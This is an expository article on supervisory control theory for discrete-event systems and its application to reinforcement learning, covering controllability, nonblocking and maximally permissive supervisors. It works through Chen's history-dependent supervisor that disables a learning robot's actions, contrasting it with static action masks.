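# Supervisory control theory in reinforcement learning: supervisors that disable an agent's actions

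## Events, languages and learning agents

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for systems that change in discrete steps, such as a factory cell or a telephone exchange. It centers on a supervisor, a component that monitors the system and blocks some of its possible next actions. Researchers have more recently applied the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent's errors can be harmful, and it makes most of them while it is still learning.

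*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) describes a wheeled robot that has a fault in its motor drive and is more likely to break down if it turns right two or more times in a row. Suppose this robot still has to learn a route to a goal, and may try anything except consecutive right turns. What kind of mechanism can enforce this restriction from the first training attempt onwards?

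A penalty in the reward gives no such guarantee, because the robot learns about the penalty by incurring it. A ban on right turns at particular corners doesn't fit the rule either, because a right turn at the same corner is harmless after a left turn and risky after a right one. The mechanism has to keep track of what the robot has just done and remove an option before the robot picks it. A supervisor does both without ever choosing the robot's next move.

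### Where the theory came from

Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, date the theory's first appearance to 1982. Engineers who worked on manufacturing, traffic, databases and logistics could simulate their systems and analyse them with queueing models, but they had no general way to derive a controller from a statement of what it should achieve. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed a method based on finite automata, a tool from computer science. Computer scientists thought the automata trivial, control engineers thought them impractical, and one journal reviewer wrote that they "have no place in control engineering". The third journal they tried accepted the paper, and Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, set out the framework that people still use. Wonham and colleagues report that industrial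 uses were still few in 2018, though one, the patient support system of an MRI scanner, had more than 6 billion states.

In supervisory control, the system being controlled, called the plant, generates events by itself, and the supervisor can only forbid some of them. This role is unusually limited. A thermostat, by contrast, can switch the heating on. Overkamp and van Schuppen, in *Control of Discrete Event Systems*, use the example of a telephone network. Subscribers lift receivers and press buttons, and the network rings bells and connects calls. A bell should not ring while the receiver is off the hook, so a supervisor can block the ring, but it cannot make anybody answer. Their model leaves out whatever selects the next event.

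The word "supervisor" marks this difference, since a "controller" in ordinary usage forces things to happen. Later work, such as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), relaxes the restriction against forcing events. Supervisors also cannot block some events, such as a machine breakdown or a lost data packet, which limits the rules they can enforce.

### Automata and languages

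A discrete-event system has discrete states and changes state only when an event occurs. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a survey of the theory's first years, give a machine with three states: Idle, Working and Down. Four events move it between them (the names here are plain-English ones):

| Event | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| start | Idle | Working |
| finish | Working | Idle |
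| break | Working | Down |
| repair | Down | Idle |

This is a finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of events, an initial state (Idle), a transition function that gives the next state for a state and an event, and a set of marked states, explained below. The transition function need not be defined for every combination of state and event. Here it has no entry for "repair" in Idle, so a repair cannot occur there.

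A string is a finite sequence of events, such as "start, break, repair". The empty string, which has no events, also counts. A language is any set of strings. The language that the machine generates is the set of all strings that one can trace through the table from Idle, so it contains "start, break" but not "start, start". This language describes the machine's behaviour by listing every sequence of events that could occur, without indicating how likely each one is.

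The prefix closure of a language consists of its strings and all their beginnings. If a language's only string is "start, finish", its prefix closure contains the empty string, "start", and "start, finish". A language is prefix-closed if it already contains every beginning of every string in it. The machine's own language is prefix-closed because the machine must complete two events before it can complete three. A rule that a supervisor enforces step by step should also be prefix-closed, because the machine cannot complete a permitted sequence if one of the steps leading to its end is forbidden.

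Marked states stand for completed tasks. Ramadge and Wonham mark Idle, so "start, finish" and "start, break, repair" are complete work cycles, while "start" alone is incomplete. The machine can keep running after it reaches a marked state.

Finite automata can express many rules, but not all. The rule "never take more parts from the buffer than someone has put in" requires a count, and if the buffer has no size limit, no finite number of states can hold it. The languages that finite automata can generate or recognise are the regular languages, and Chen restricts specifications (the languages of permitted action sequences) to regular, prefix-closed ones. The robot's rule needs only two states, one for "the last action was a right turn" and one for everything else. The first state has no transition for another right turn.

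The remaining tool is the product of two automata, which runs them side by side. Suppose the factory decides that a machine must not start again after a repair. A second automaton can express this rule with two states, Fresh and Repaired. It begins in Fresh, where all four events are possible. A repair moves it to Repaired, where it has no transition for "start". In the product of machine and rule, each state is a pair, and the initial state is (Idle, Fresh). An event can occur only if both automata have a transition for it, and then both move. A pair is marked if both of its members are marked, and here both states of the rule count as marked.

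Of the six possible pairs, the system can reach four: (Idle, Fresh), (Working, Fresh), (Down, Fresh) and (Idle, Repaired). Idle appears twice, once with "start" available and once without, so the product's state contains information that the machine's own state does not. The product's language is the intersection of the machine's language and the rule's language, which is the set of strings that are both physically possible and allowed by the rule.

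The joint model can become very large because the numbers of states multiply. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with ten machines of five states each, whose joint model has about 10 million states.

### How the robot learns its route

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

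Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that letting policies depend on the whole history gains nothing, because some policy that looks only at the current state is always optimal. The rule about right turns, however, concerns the history, and no list of what the robot may do in each state can express it unless the state includes the last turn. This is why the language of strings adds something to the standard model.

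The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size. The optimal action values, Q*, are the highest that any policy can achieve. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest value in each state. For the task with no supervisor, these values are the unrestricted optimum (Chen calls them intrinsic optimums).

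Q-learning estimates Q* without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table with one number for each state-action pair. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum is taken over all actions b in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is 2, the robot receives a reward of −1 for the step, the best entry in the new state is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket equals −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6.

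The maximum in that formula assumes that the agent will act as well as possible next time, whatever it actually does. The agent can therefore learn about one policy while following another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that even a fully random policy is enough to gather the experience. This suggests that a supervisor could restrict the robot's actions during training without changing what it learns.

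The most common way to gather experience is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest current estimate. If the robot has three actions and ε is 0.1, each has at least a one-in-thirty chance of being chosen at every step.

Some such randomness is necessary. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates are suitable, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They acknowledged that this last condition might look strong, but argued that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker one. If the robot never turns right at some corner, the entry for that turn stays at its initial value, even though the turn may be the start of the best route.

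The requirements on the learning rates imply the same condition. For each state-action pair, the rates must sum to infinity, so that the updates can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of chance fades. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. But these sums grow only when the agent visits the pair, as *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) explains, so a pair visited finitely many times cannot meet the first.

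The convergence result is well established. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gave the first proof of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That version assumes a fixed policy under which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, which again implies that it visits every pair infinitely often. The 1992 theorem is more useful here because it places no condition on how the agent selects its actions, as long as those visits happen.

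Epsilon-greedy exploration does not guarantee the visits by itself. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and there must be no non-goal region that it can enter but not leave. Chen assumes that each episode begins at a fixed initial state and ends at a goal, that every state is reachable, and that a goal is reachable from every state. Every action in every non-goal state then has some chance of occurring in each episode, so it occurs infinitely often over endless episodes. A supervisor may prevent this by disabling actions.

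### Treating a learner as a plant

Supervisory control theory can be applied to a learning agent by treating each action as an event. When the robot turns left, it generates the symbol "left", and the symbols generated during an episode form a string.

| Supervisory control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Event | Action |
| String | The actions taken since the episode began |
| Plant | The agent acting in its environment |
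| Language | The agent's exploration behaviour: every action sequence it can produce |
| Marked state | Goal state |

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) defines a supervisor as a function from a finite sequence of actions to a set of admissible actions. Chen models the environment as an automaton in which every action is possible in every state, and combines it with the agent's exploration policy to form the plant. Because the policy gives every action some probability, the strings that the agent produces over many episodes gradually cover the environment's whole language. With a supervisor, the policy chooses from the admissible set, which the supervisor updates after each action.

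An agent's actions match the theory's events imperfectly in at least two ways. One is that an action does not capture everything that happens. If a robot's wheels slip, the same command leads to a different place, so the string of commands no longer determines where the robot is. Chen's environment is deterministic, so this problem does not arise there. In other environments, the model may have to include the slip as a separate event that no supervisor can disable.

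The other mismatch is that a learner chooses its actions to gain reward, while a plant has no aim. This probably matters less for enforcement, because a supervisor that keeps every possible string within the specification does so however the agent chooses among the permitted actions. It matters more for what the agent does within the specification and what it learns. A learner will tend to find whichever permitted sequences yield the most reward, including any that the designers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Unlike a plant, a learner also changes with experience, so each disabled action alters the data from which it estimates its values. For example, a robot that has never turned right at some corner has learned nothing about what lies that way.

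## What a supervisor can enforce

Engineers can stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down while it runs. Supervisory control theory therefore splits a plant's events into controllable events (Σc), which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable events (Σu), which it cannot. For the machine with the states Idle, Working and Down, "start" and "repair" naturally count as controllable, and "finish" and "break" as uncontrollable.

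Uncontrollable events need not be faults. Overkamp and van Schuppen mention an alarm that goes off when water rises above a certain level. A supervisor can observe the alarm but not block it, so it can prevent the alarm only by blocking an earlier event, such as the closing of a waste gate. Much of the theory is about how early the supervisor has to step in and how much harmless behaviour this rules out.

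### The supervised system

Let G be the plant and L(G) the language it generates. After each string s in L(G), a supervisor V enables a set of events V(s), which must contain every uncontrollable event. Some writers instead let V(s) be the set of disabled events, as Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026) do in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*. The two conventions are equivalent.

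The plant under supervision, written V/G, generates the closed-loop language L(V/G). Three rules define it:

1. The empty string belongs to L(V/G).
2. If s belongs to L(V/G), and the event σ is both possible in the plant after s and enabled by V(s), then sσ (s followed by σ) also belongs to it.
3. No other string belongs to it.

There are usually infinitely many strings, so a supervisor can't store a separate decision for each one. A finite automaton is often enough instead. In Ramadge and Wonham's construction, the automaton runs alongside the plant and updates its state with each event, and each state has a set of enabled events.

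### The controllability theorem

Let K be a specification, here a nonempty set of strings that the plant can generate, and let K̄ be its prefix closure. Can some supervisor make the closed-loop language exactly K̄, so that it permits everything in K̄ and nothing else? Ramadge and Wonham proved that one can if and only if

K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄.

Here K̄Σu is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a string in K̄. Intersecting it with L(G) keeps only the strings that the plant can produce, and the condition requires all of these to be in K̄. A specification is controllable if it meets this condition, which means that no uncontrollable event can take the plant from permitted to forbidden behaviour.

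The rule that the machine must not start again after a repair is controllable, because only a "start" can violate it and the supervisor can disable "start". The rule that the machine must never break down is not controllable, because it permits "start", after which "break" can occur and the supervisor cannot disable it.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose a supervisor V achieves L(V/G) = K̄. Take any string s in K̄ and any uncontrollable event u that the plant can generate after s. V has to enable u, so su belongs to L(V/G), which is K̄. The condition therefore holds.

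Now suppose that the condition holds. After each string s in K̄, let V enable all uncontrollable events, plus each controllable event σ for which sσ is in K̄. The empty string belongs to both L(V/G) and K̄. Suppose the two languages agree on all strings of length n, and let s be one that they share. Consider any event σ that the plant can generate after s:

- If σ is controllable, V enables it exactly when sσ is in K̄.
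- If σ is uncontrollable, V enables it, and the condition puts sσ in K̄.

Every longer string in either language extends a shorter string in the same language, so the two languages also agree on strings of length n + 1. By induction, they are equal.

The second half of the proof also shows how to build the supervisor. If the specification is controllable, its own automaton can serve as the supervisor, because the events missing from each state are the ones to disable. Controllability is easy to check by building the product of plant and specification and looking for a reachable state in which the plant can generate an uncontrollable event that the specification does not permit. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, restate the theorem for Markov decision processes, so that designers can apply it before training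 starts.

### Being able to finish

A plant can obey its specification and still get stuck halfway through a task. Let Lm(G) be the set of strings that end in a marked state. Each of these strings represents a completed task. The strings that still complete a task under supervision are Lm(V/G) = L(V/G) ∩ Lm(G). The supervisor is nonblocking if every string in L(V/G) is a prefix of some string in Lm(V/G), so that the plant can still complete a task whatever it has done so far.

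Suppose K is now a nonempty set of completed tasks, and the supervisor should permit exactly these without ever blocking. Controllability is still necessary, but Ramadge and Wonham add a second condition:

K = K̄ ∩ Lm(G).

This means that K must include every beginning of its strings that is itself a completed task. Consider a machine that can only start and finish, and let K contain only the string "start, finish, start, finish". After the first "finish", the machine is back in Idle, which is a marked state, so "start, finish" is a completed task that K leaves out. Any supervisor that allows the longer string must also allow this shorter one.

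If both conditions hold, the supervisor from the earlier proof gives L(V/G) = K̄. The completed tasks are then K̄ ∩ Lm(G), which equals K by the second condition, and every string in K̄ can be extended to a completed task. Conversely, if a nonblocking supervisor completes exactly the tasks in K, its closed-loop language must be K̄. K is then controllable by the first theorem, and the second condition follows from the definition of Lm(V/G). Liu and colleagues avoid the second condition by letting the supervisor determine which strings count as complete, so controllability is enough.

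The definition can miss blocking when the same event can lead to different states. Overkamp and van Schuppen describe a system in which event a may lead to either of two states, and the rules forbid b after a. If a supervisor disables b, the system gets stuck in the state where b is the only possible event. But the string "a, c" is still possible through the other state, so the language looks nonblocking. They therefore also record which sets of events the system might refuse after each string. The same problem can affect a robot whose wheels slip.

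### The largest enforceable part

When a specification is not controllable, the supervisor has to permit less than the specification does. It could disable everything it can, and Wonham and colleagues note that this often solves the problem trivially. The supervisor should therefore also be maximally permissive, meaning that it disables no more than the specification requires. It isn't obvious that there is a single such supervisor, since there might be several, each permitting something that the others forbid.

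This cannot happen, because the union of two controllable languages contained in K is also controllable. Let K1 and K2 be the two languages, and let s be the beginning of some string in their union. Then s is the beginning of a string in K1 or K2, say K1. If an uncontrollable event u can follow s, then su is also the beginning of a string in K1, because K1 is controllable. That string is also in the union, so the union meets the condition for controllability.

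The argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many, so the union of all the controllable languages contained in K is also controllable. This union is the largest controllable language contained in K and is called the supremal controllable sublanguage.

Let M be the largest controllable sublanguage of K. If K satisfies the marking condition K = K̄ ∩ Lm(G), then M satisfies it too, because M̄ ∩ Lm(G) lies within K and has the same prefix closure as M, so it is controllable and M must already contain it. If M is not empty, a nonblocking supervisor can therefore enforce it. Any other nonblocking supervisor that keeps to K permits only a subset of what this one permits, so designers don't have to weigh one safe supervisor against another, at least in this basic setting. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a best solution may not exist in models with communication delays or simultaneous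 events. There is generally no best solution for limits on the probability of a violation either.

The largest controllable part may be of little use. If the rule is that the machine must never break down, that part contains only the empty string, because the supervisor can prevent a breakdown only by keeping the machine from starting.

Liu and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a robot travels to a goal near a danger zone. The specification permits three routes, written as the event strings acb, adf and bcf. Event d is an uncontrollable movement caused by a disturbance. It is harmless after a, but after a followed by c it carries the robot into the danger zone. The supervisor must therefore rule out acb, even though that route is safe, and the largest controllable part of the specification is {adf, bcf}.

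To enforce it, the supervisor disables c after a, along with another event, e, that the specification excludes. Only d, the disturbance, can then follow a, so a robot that begins with a has to wait for an event outside its control to push it towards the goal. This supervisor still counts as nonblocking, because the definition requires only that the robot can finish.

When designers write several rules and build a supervisor for each, the supervisors running together enforce the intersection of the rules. If each rule is prefix-closed and controllable, the intersection is controllable too. But two supervisors that are nonblocking separately can block when they run together. For example, if one lets a vehicle reach its destination only by the north road and the other only by the south road, the vehicle can never arrive.

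### Computing the supervisor

The definition of the largest controllable part involves a union of possibly infinitely many languages, so it does not provide a way to compute it. If the plant and specification are finite automata, a loop that deletes states can do so:

1. Build the product of the plant and the specification.
2. Delete the bad states: those that the specification rules out, and those in which the plant can generate an uncontrollable event that the specification does not permit.
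3. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Delete every state that can no longer reach a marked state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The supervisor tracks the current product state and disables each controllable event that would lead to a deleted state or directly break the specification. If the loop deletes the initial state, no suitable supervisor exists.

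The loop must end because there are finitely many states to delete. It can work with states instead of strings because all strings that lead to the same product state have the same possible continuations. Every deletion is necessary. Uncontrollable events alone can lead from a state deleted in step 2 or 3 to a violation or to a state the supervisor must avoid, and the plant can't finish from a state deleted in step 4. Once nothing changes, the remaining states have neither problem, so no more need to be deleted and the result is maximally permissive.

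The two kinds of deletion have to be repeated because each can make the other necessary. Removing a state that cannot reach a marked state may leave another state with an uncontrollable event that leads to the removed one. That second state must then be removed too, which may cut off others from the marked states. Ramadge and Wonham show that their version of the computation takes at most mn rounds for a plant with m states and a specification with n, though m and n can be enormous in a system with many components.

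The supervisor can be much simpler than the product. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move between five rooms through one-way doors, each usable by only one of the animals. The supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The product has 25 states, but a two-state supervisor is enough. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in.

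### Two machines and a buffer

A production line with two machines and a buffer that holds one part illustrates the method. Machine one puts each part it finishes into the buffer, and machine two takes a part from the buffer each time it starts. The supervisor can disable the start of either machine, but nothing can stop a machine from finishing once it has started. The specification is that machine one must not finish while the buffer is full, and machine two must not start while the buffer is empty.

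Each machine is either idle or working, and the buffer is either empty or full, so the product has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. State A is the initial state and the only marked one.

| State | Machine one | Buffer | Machine two | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | empty | idle | start 1 → B |
| B | working | empty | idle | finish 1 → C |
| C | idle | full | idle | start 1 → G; start 2 → D |
| D | idle | empty | working | start 1 → E; finish 2 → A |
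| E | working | empty | working | finish 1 → F; finish 2 → B |
| F | idle | full | working | start 1 → H; finish 2 → C |
| G | working | full | idle | start 2 → E; finish 1 → overflow |
| H | working | full | working | finish 2 → G; finish 1 → overflow |

G and H are bad states. In both, the buffer is full and machine one is working, so it may finish at any moment with nowhere to put the part. Step 2 of the loop deletes both states.

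Step 3 checks for uncontrollable events that lead from the other six states into G or H. There are none, because the only event that leads there is "start 1", from C or F, and the supervisor can disable it in both states. Step 4 checks that the six states can still reach A. They can, because B leads to C, C to D, and D to A, while E leads to B and F leads to C. Nothing more needs deleting, so the loop ends with six states.

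The resulting supervisor disables "start 1" when the buffer is full and "start 2" when it is empty. The ban on "start 2" comes directly from the specification. Starting machine one never breaks the specification itself, but the supervisor disables "start 1" because it cannot prevent an overflow once the machine has started.

This caution rules out some safe sequences. The sequence "start 1, finish 1, start 1, start 2, finish 1" never overflows the buffer, because machine two takes the first part before machine one finishes the second. The specification permits it, but the supervisor blocks the third event because machine two might not start in time and the supervisor cannot force it to.

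In another version of the example, the machines can also break down. A course exercise from the University of Verona attributes this version to Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper. If repairs return a machine to idle and a breakdown destroys the part in it, the product has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. The loop deletes the three states in which machine one is working and the buffer is full. The three states in which machine one is down and the buffer is full then become unreachable, because machine one could reach them only by breaking down while the buffer was full. Twelve states remain, and machine one is still forbidden to start when the buffer is full.

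### When some events are invisible

So far we have assumed that the supervisor sees every event, but in practice sensors miss some. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard model, in which a projection P erases the unobservable events from a string and the supervisor decides based on what is left. If two strings look the same after the erasure, the supervisor has to make the same decision for both.

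Suppose the supervisor of the production line cannot see machine two start. The histories "start 1, finish 1" and "start 1, finish 1, start 2" then look the same to it. The buffer is full after the first history and empty after the second, so "start 1" is dangerous only after the first. The supervisor has to disable "start 1" in both cases and wait until it sees machine two finish. The two machines then never work at the same time, and only the states A, B, C and D remain.

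The general condition is observability. If two permitted histories look alike to the supervisor and a controllable event is possible after both, the specification must permit that event after both or after neither. A supervisor can exactly enforce a prefix-closed specification if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable.

The union of observable languages may not be observable, so there may be no single best supervisor. For example, a robot might be allowed to pick up a load and to drive down a ramp, but not to drive down the ramp while loaded. If the supervisor cannot see whether the robot has picked anything up, it can either disable the ramp or disable loading until the robot has gone down the ramp. Both solutions are safe, but each permits something the other forbids, and the specification gives no reason to prefer either.

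Wonham and colleagues describe two conditions, both stricter than observability, that guarantee a largest solution. Normality is older and simpler, but it allows the supervisor to disable only events it can observe, and the largest normal solution may permit nothing even where some observable solution exists. Relative observability, introduced in 2015, is less strict than normality and does not limit the supervisor to disabling observable events.

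### Supervisors that can also force events

Many real controllers can force events as well as forbid them, for example by turning a traffic light green or starting a pump. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds forcible events to the theory. When a supervisor forces an event, it happens before any other event can, including an uncontrollable one. A supervisor may be able to force an event that it cannot disable. For example, an air traffic controller can order a plane to land soon but cannot keep it in the air forever.

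Their condition for enforcing a specification is weaker than ordinary controllability. After each permitted history, either no uncontrollable event leads outside the specification, as controllability requires, or the specification permits at least one forcible event next and no unforcible ones. The second option covers cases where the supervisor must force an event to prevent a violation, since forcing rules out every unforcible event. If there are no forcible events, the condition is the same as ordinary controllability.

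On the production line, forcing events lets the supervisor keep states it would otherwise have to remove. If it can force "start 2", state G is no longer bad, because machine two can empty the buffer before machine one finishes. H is still bad because machine two is busy and cannot start, so seven states remain. If the supervisor can also force "finish 2", it can get from H to G and from there to E, so all eight remain. It is less clear whether a real machine could be made to finish on command.

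Unions still preserve the relaxed condition, so a largest solution exists. Reniers and Cai compute it with a modified loop that also tracks which states depend on forcing, because such a state becomes bad if later deletions remove all of its forcible events. The solution is maximally permissive in a slightly weaker sense than before, because it lists every forcible event that would work, but the supervisor has to pick one of them during operation.

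A best solution is not guaranteed when a supervisor forces events under partial observation. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* considers supervisors that can force events but not disable them. Forcing an event may prevent a violation after one history but displace a harmless event after another history that looks the same to the supervisor. The paper gives an exact condition for when such a supervisor exists, but shows that neither unions nor intersections preserve it. Several supervisors may therefore be maximally permissive, meaning that none can safely permit more, even though each permits behaviour that the others rule out.

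## A supervisor that remembers, and a static mask that does not

In Chen's version of the theory, every event is an action of the agent and the supervisor can disable any of them, so the theory no longer includes breakdowns, alarms and disturbances. A supervisor Π: L(G) → 2^A maps each action sequence to a set of actions, where G is the environment, A is the set of all actions, and 2^A is the set of all subsets of A. After the sequence l, the agent may choose only from the admissible set Π(l). Its behaviour policy, the policy it follows during training, must give probability zero to every action outside that set.

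When the supervisor disables an action, the probabilities of the remaining actions still have to sum to one. Suppose a robot chooses between up, right, down and left by epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. While all four actions are enabled, each has a probability of at least 0.025. If the supervisor disables "right", each of the other three has a probability of at least 0.033. If "right" had the highest estimate, the greedy choice becomes the action with the highest estimate among those three. Chen doesn't specify these details and only requires that every enabled action keeps a nonzero probability.

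The definition demands little of the supervisor itself. Chen notes that even a mechanism that disables actions at random would count.

### One turn of the loop

Chen's examples use a grid of four rows and four columns, with cells numbered from 0 at the top left to 15 at the bottom right. The robot starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 15. Each action moves it one cell, or leaves it where it is if it runs into the border. The rule against two consecutive right turns becomes a rule against two consecutive "right" moves. At time step t, the loop runs as follows:

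1. The supervisor takes the sequence l_t of actions since the episode began and returns the admissible set Π(l_t).
2. The behaviour policy picks an action A_t from this set.
3. The environment moves the robot to its next state and returns a reward.
4. The supervisor adds the action to its record, so that l_{t+1} = l_t A_t, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

If the robot's first action is "right", the next admissible set is {up, down, left}. If it then moves down, all four actions are available again.

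The record is empty at the start of each episode, so a "right" that ends one episode and a "right" that begins the next don't count as consecutive. With a real motor fault, designers might have to carry the last action over into the next episode.

The language of the supervised agent, L(Π/G), is defined recursively, as in the general theory. In Chen's environments every action is possible in every state, so a sequence la is in the language exactly when l is in the language and a is in Π(l). Under the robot's rule, the language contains all four sequences of one action, 15 of the 16 sequences of two, and 57 of the 64 sequences of three.

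### An effective supervisor always exists

Chen calls a supervisor effective if L(Π/G) equals the specification K. A supervisor that disables every action never violates K, but it isn't effective because it blocks sequences that K permits.

For any nonempty, prefix-closed K, the following supervisor is effective:

Π(l) = {a ∈ A : la ∈ K}.

This follows from the controllability theorem, whose proof builds the same supervisor. Here there are no uncontrollable events, so the left side of the condition K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄ is empty and every specification meets it. Raman and colleagues observe that in this case supervisory control closely resembles choosing a policy for a Markov decision process.

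As in the general theory, a finite automaton H that generates K can serve as the supervisor. The admissible set contains the actions for which H's current state has a transition. Lima's lecture slides *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* (2002) give a recipe for building H when the rule forbids a pattern of events. H has one state for each proper prefix of the pattern, including the empty one, and its current state is the longest of these that matches the end of the sequence so far. When only the last event of the pattern is missing, H has no transition for that event. H has two states if the forbidden pattern is "right, right" and three if it is three consecutive "right" moves.

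None of this uses the environment's transitions, because the supervisor only has to read the robot's actions. Chen concludes that one can build an effective supervisor without any model of the environment. This is true, but it helps most with rules about actions alone. For the rule "never enter cell 6", the action sequences that obey it form a regular language, but an automaton for that language has to track where each sequence leads, so it must contain a map of the grid. Chen mentions unsafe states as one reason to restrict an agent, and for these the designer still needs the model to write H.

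A rule about actions can also fail to serve its purpose if nobody checks it against the environment. To stop the robot from moving back and forth between two cells, Chen forbids "down" directly after "up" and "left" directly after "right". In the top row, "up" leaves the robot where it is, but the supervisor still disables "down", even though that move would take the robot somewhere new.

### The same cell on different visits

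A static mask assigns a fixed set of permitted actions to each environment state. If it forbids "right" in cell 1, it does so on every visit. The supervisor's answer in cell 1 depends on how the robot got there:

| Actions so far | Current cell | Admissible set |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | up, down, left |
| right, up | 1 | up, right, down, left |
| down, right, up | 1 | up, right, down, left |

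In the second row of the table, the robot has hit the top border and is still in cell 1, but "right" is available again.

A static mask can enforce the same rule, but it has to forbid more moves. Wherever it permits "right", it must forbid "right" in the next cell to the right, because the robot could arrive there by moving right. It must also forbid "right" in the last column, where a robot that runs into the border could do so again. This leaves at most two cells in each row. However, to cross from the second column to the third, the robot needs "right" in the second column of some row, and the mask can't permit it anywhere else in that row. A mask that lets the robot reach the goal can therefore permit "right" in at most seven of the 15 non-goal cells. Under the supervisor, the robot can use "right" in all 15, on visits when the rule allows it, and this difference affects what it can learn.

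Four masks reach this limit, one for each row where the crossing could lie, and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. Butez, Lafortune and Wang describe the same two drawbacks more generally in *State-Partition-Based Control of Discrete Event Systems for Enforcement of Regular Language Specifications*. They study supervisors that sort the plant's original states into legal and illegal ones and permit every transition between legal states, which is even more restrictive than a static mask. Such supervisors generally permit less than the best supervisor with memory, and there may be several best ones that permit different behavior.

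They accept these drawbacks because their application is software in which several threads run at once. A supervisor that has to update its record after every event effectively makes the threads run one at a time.

### An exact test

A supervisor that takes histories as input may still ignore them. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, call a supervisor state-based if it gives the same answer after any two sequences that lead to the same state. Sequences that the supervisor itself prevents can be left out, since they never occur, and so can goal states, where the episode ends. The test is then:

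A supervisor reduces to a static mask on environment states if and only if Π(l₁) = Π(l₂) for all permitted sequences l₁ and l₂ that reach the same non-goal state.

If the condition holds, the mask for a state s is the admissible set after any permitted sequence that reaches s. Conversely, a static mask gives the same set on every visit to s, so the condition must hold. A single pair of sequences is enough to violate the condition, as "right" and "right, up" do for the robot's rule.

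The result depends on the environment as well as the rule. Every supervisor passes if only one sequence leads to each state, as in a maze whose paths branch but never rejoin and where the robot can't turn back or stand still.

When H is finite and the environment is known, a finite check is enough, even if there are infinitely many sequences to compare. The designer builds the product of H and G and, for each non-goal environment state, finds all the reachable pairs that contain it. If, for each of these states, the supervisor enables the same actions in all its pairs, a static mask could replace the supervisor.

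### What counts as the state

Now let the state be the pair (s, q), called the product state, where s is the environment state and q is the current state of H. The admissible set depends only on q, so it is the same whenever the robot returns to the same pair. Every supervisor that a finite automaton can implement is therefore a static mask on product states.

In the grid, q records whether the last action was "right". The robot can reach 28 of the 32 possible pairs of cell and q, because it can't enter the left column by moving right. Cell 1 becomes two product states, and the supervisor always permits "right" in one of them and never in the other.

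Lima calls this state splitting. How far a state splits depends on the rule. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that stays in one state while it grinds beans and brews. The specification permits either one grinding step and two brewing steps, or two grinding steps and three brewing steps. A supervisor has to distinguish six situations within that state, which a static mask on the machine's own states couldn't do: nothing ground yet, one grinding step done, three brewing steps left, two left, one left, and coffee ready to pour.

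Ehlers and colleagues also prove a more general result that covers uncontrollable events and the nonblocking requirement. Once the product has built the specification into the plant, the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor is always state-based. The same continuations are possible from a product state however the system reached it, so the supervisor does not need to treat two visits differently.

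Whether a supervisor is a static mask depends on how the "state" is defined. If the state is the whole history, even a supervisor with an unlimited counter is a static mask.

A product state can also hold more information than the supervisor needs, but finding the smallest adequate memory is hard. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that the basic control problem is easy to solve with dynamic programming when the supervisor sees every event, but becomes computationally intractable if the supervisor must have as few states as possible.

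### Did earlier methods only use static masks?

Chen presents history-dependent disablement as the main novelty of the approach. According to Chen, essentially all the earlier methods in the survey prune actions statically, so an action ruled out in a state is ruled out on every visit to it. This is a fair description of methods that label particular states or state-action pairs as dangerous.

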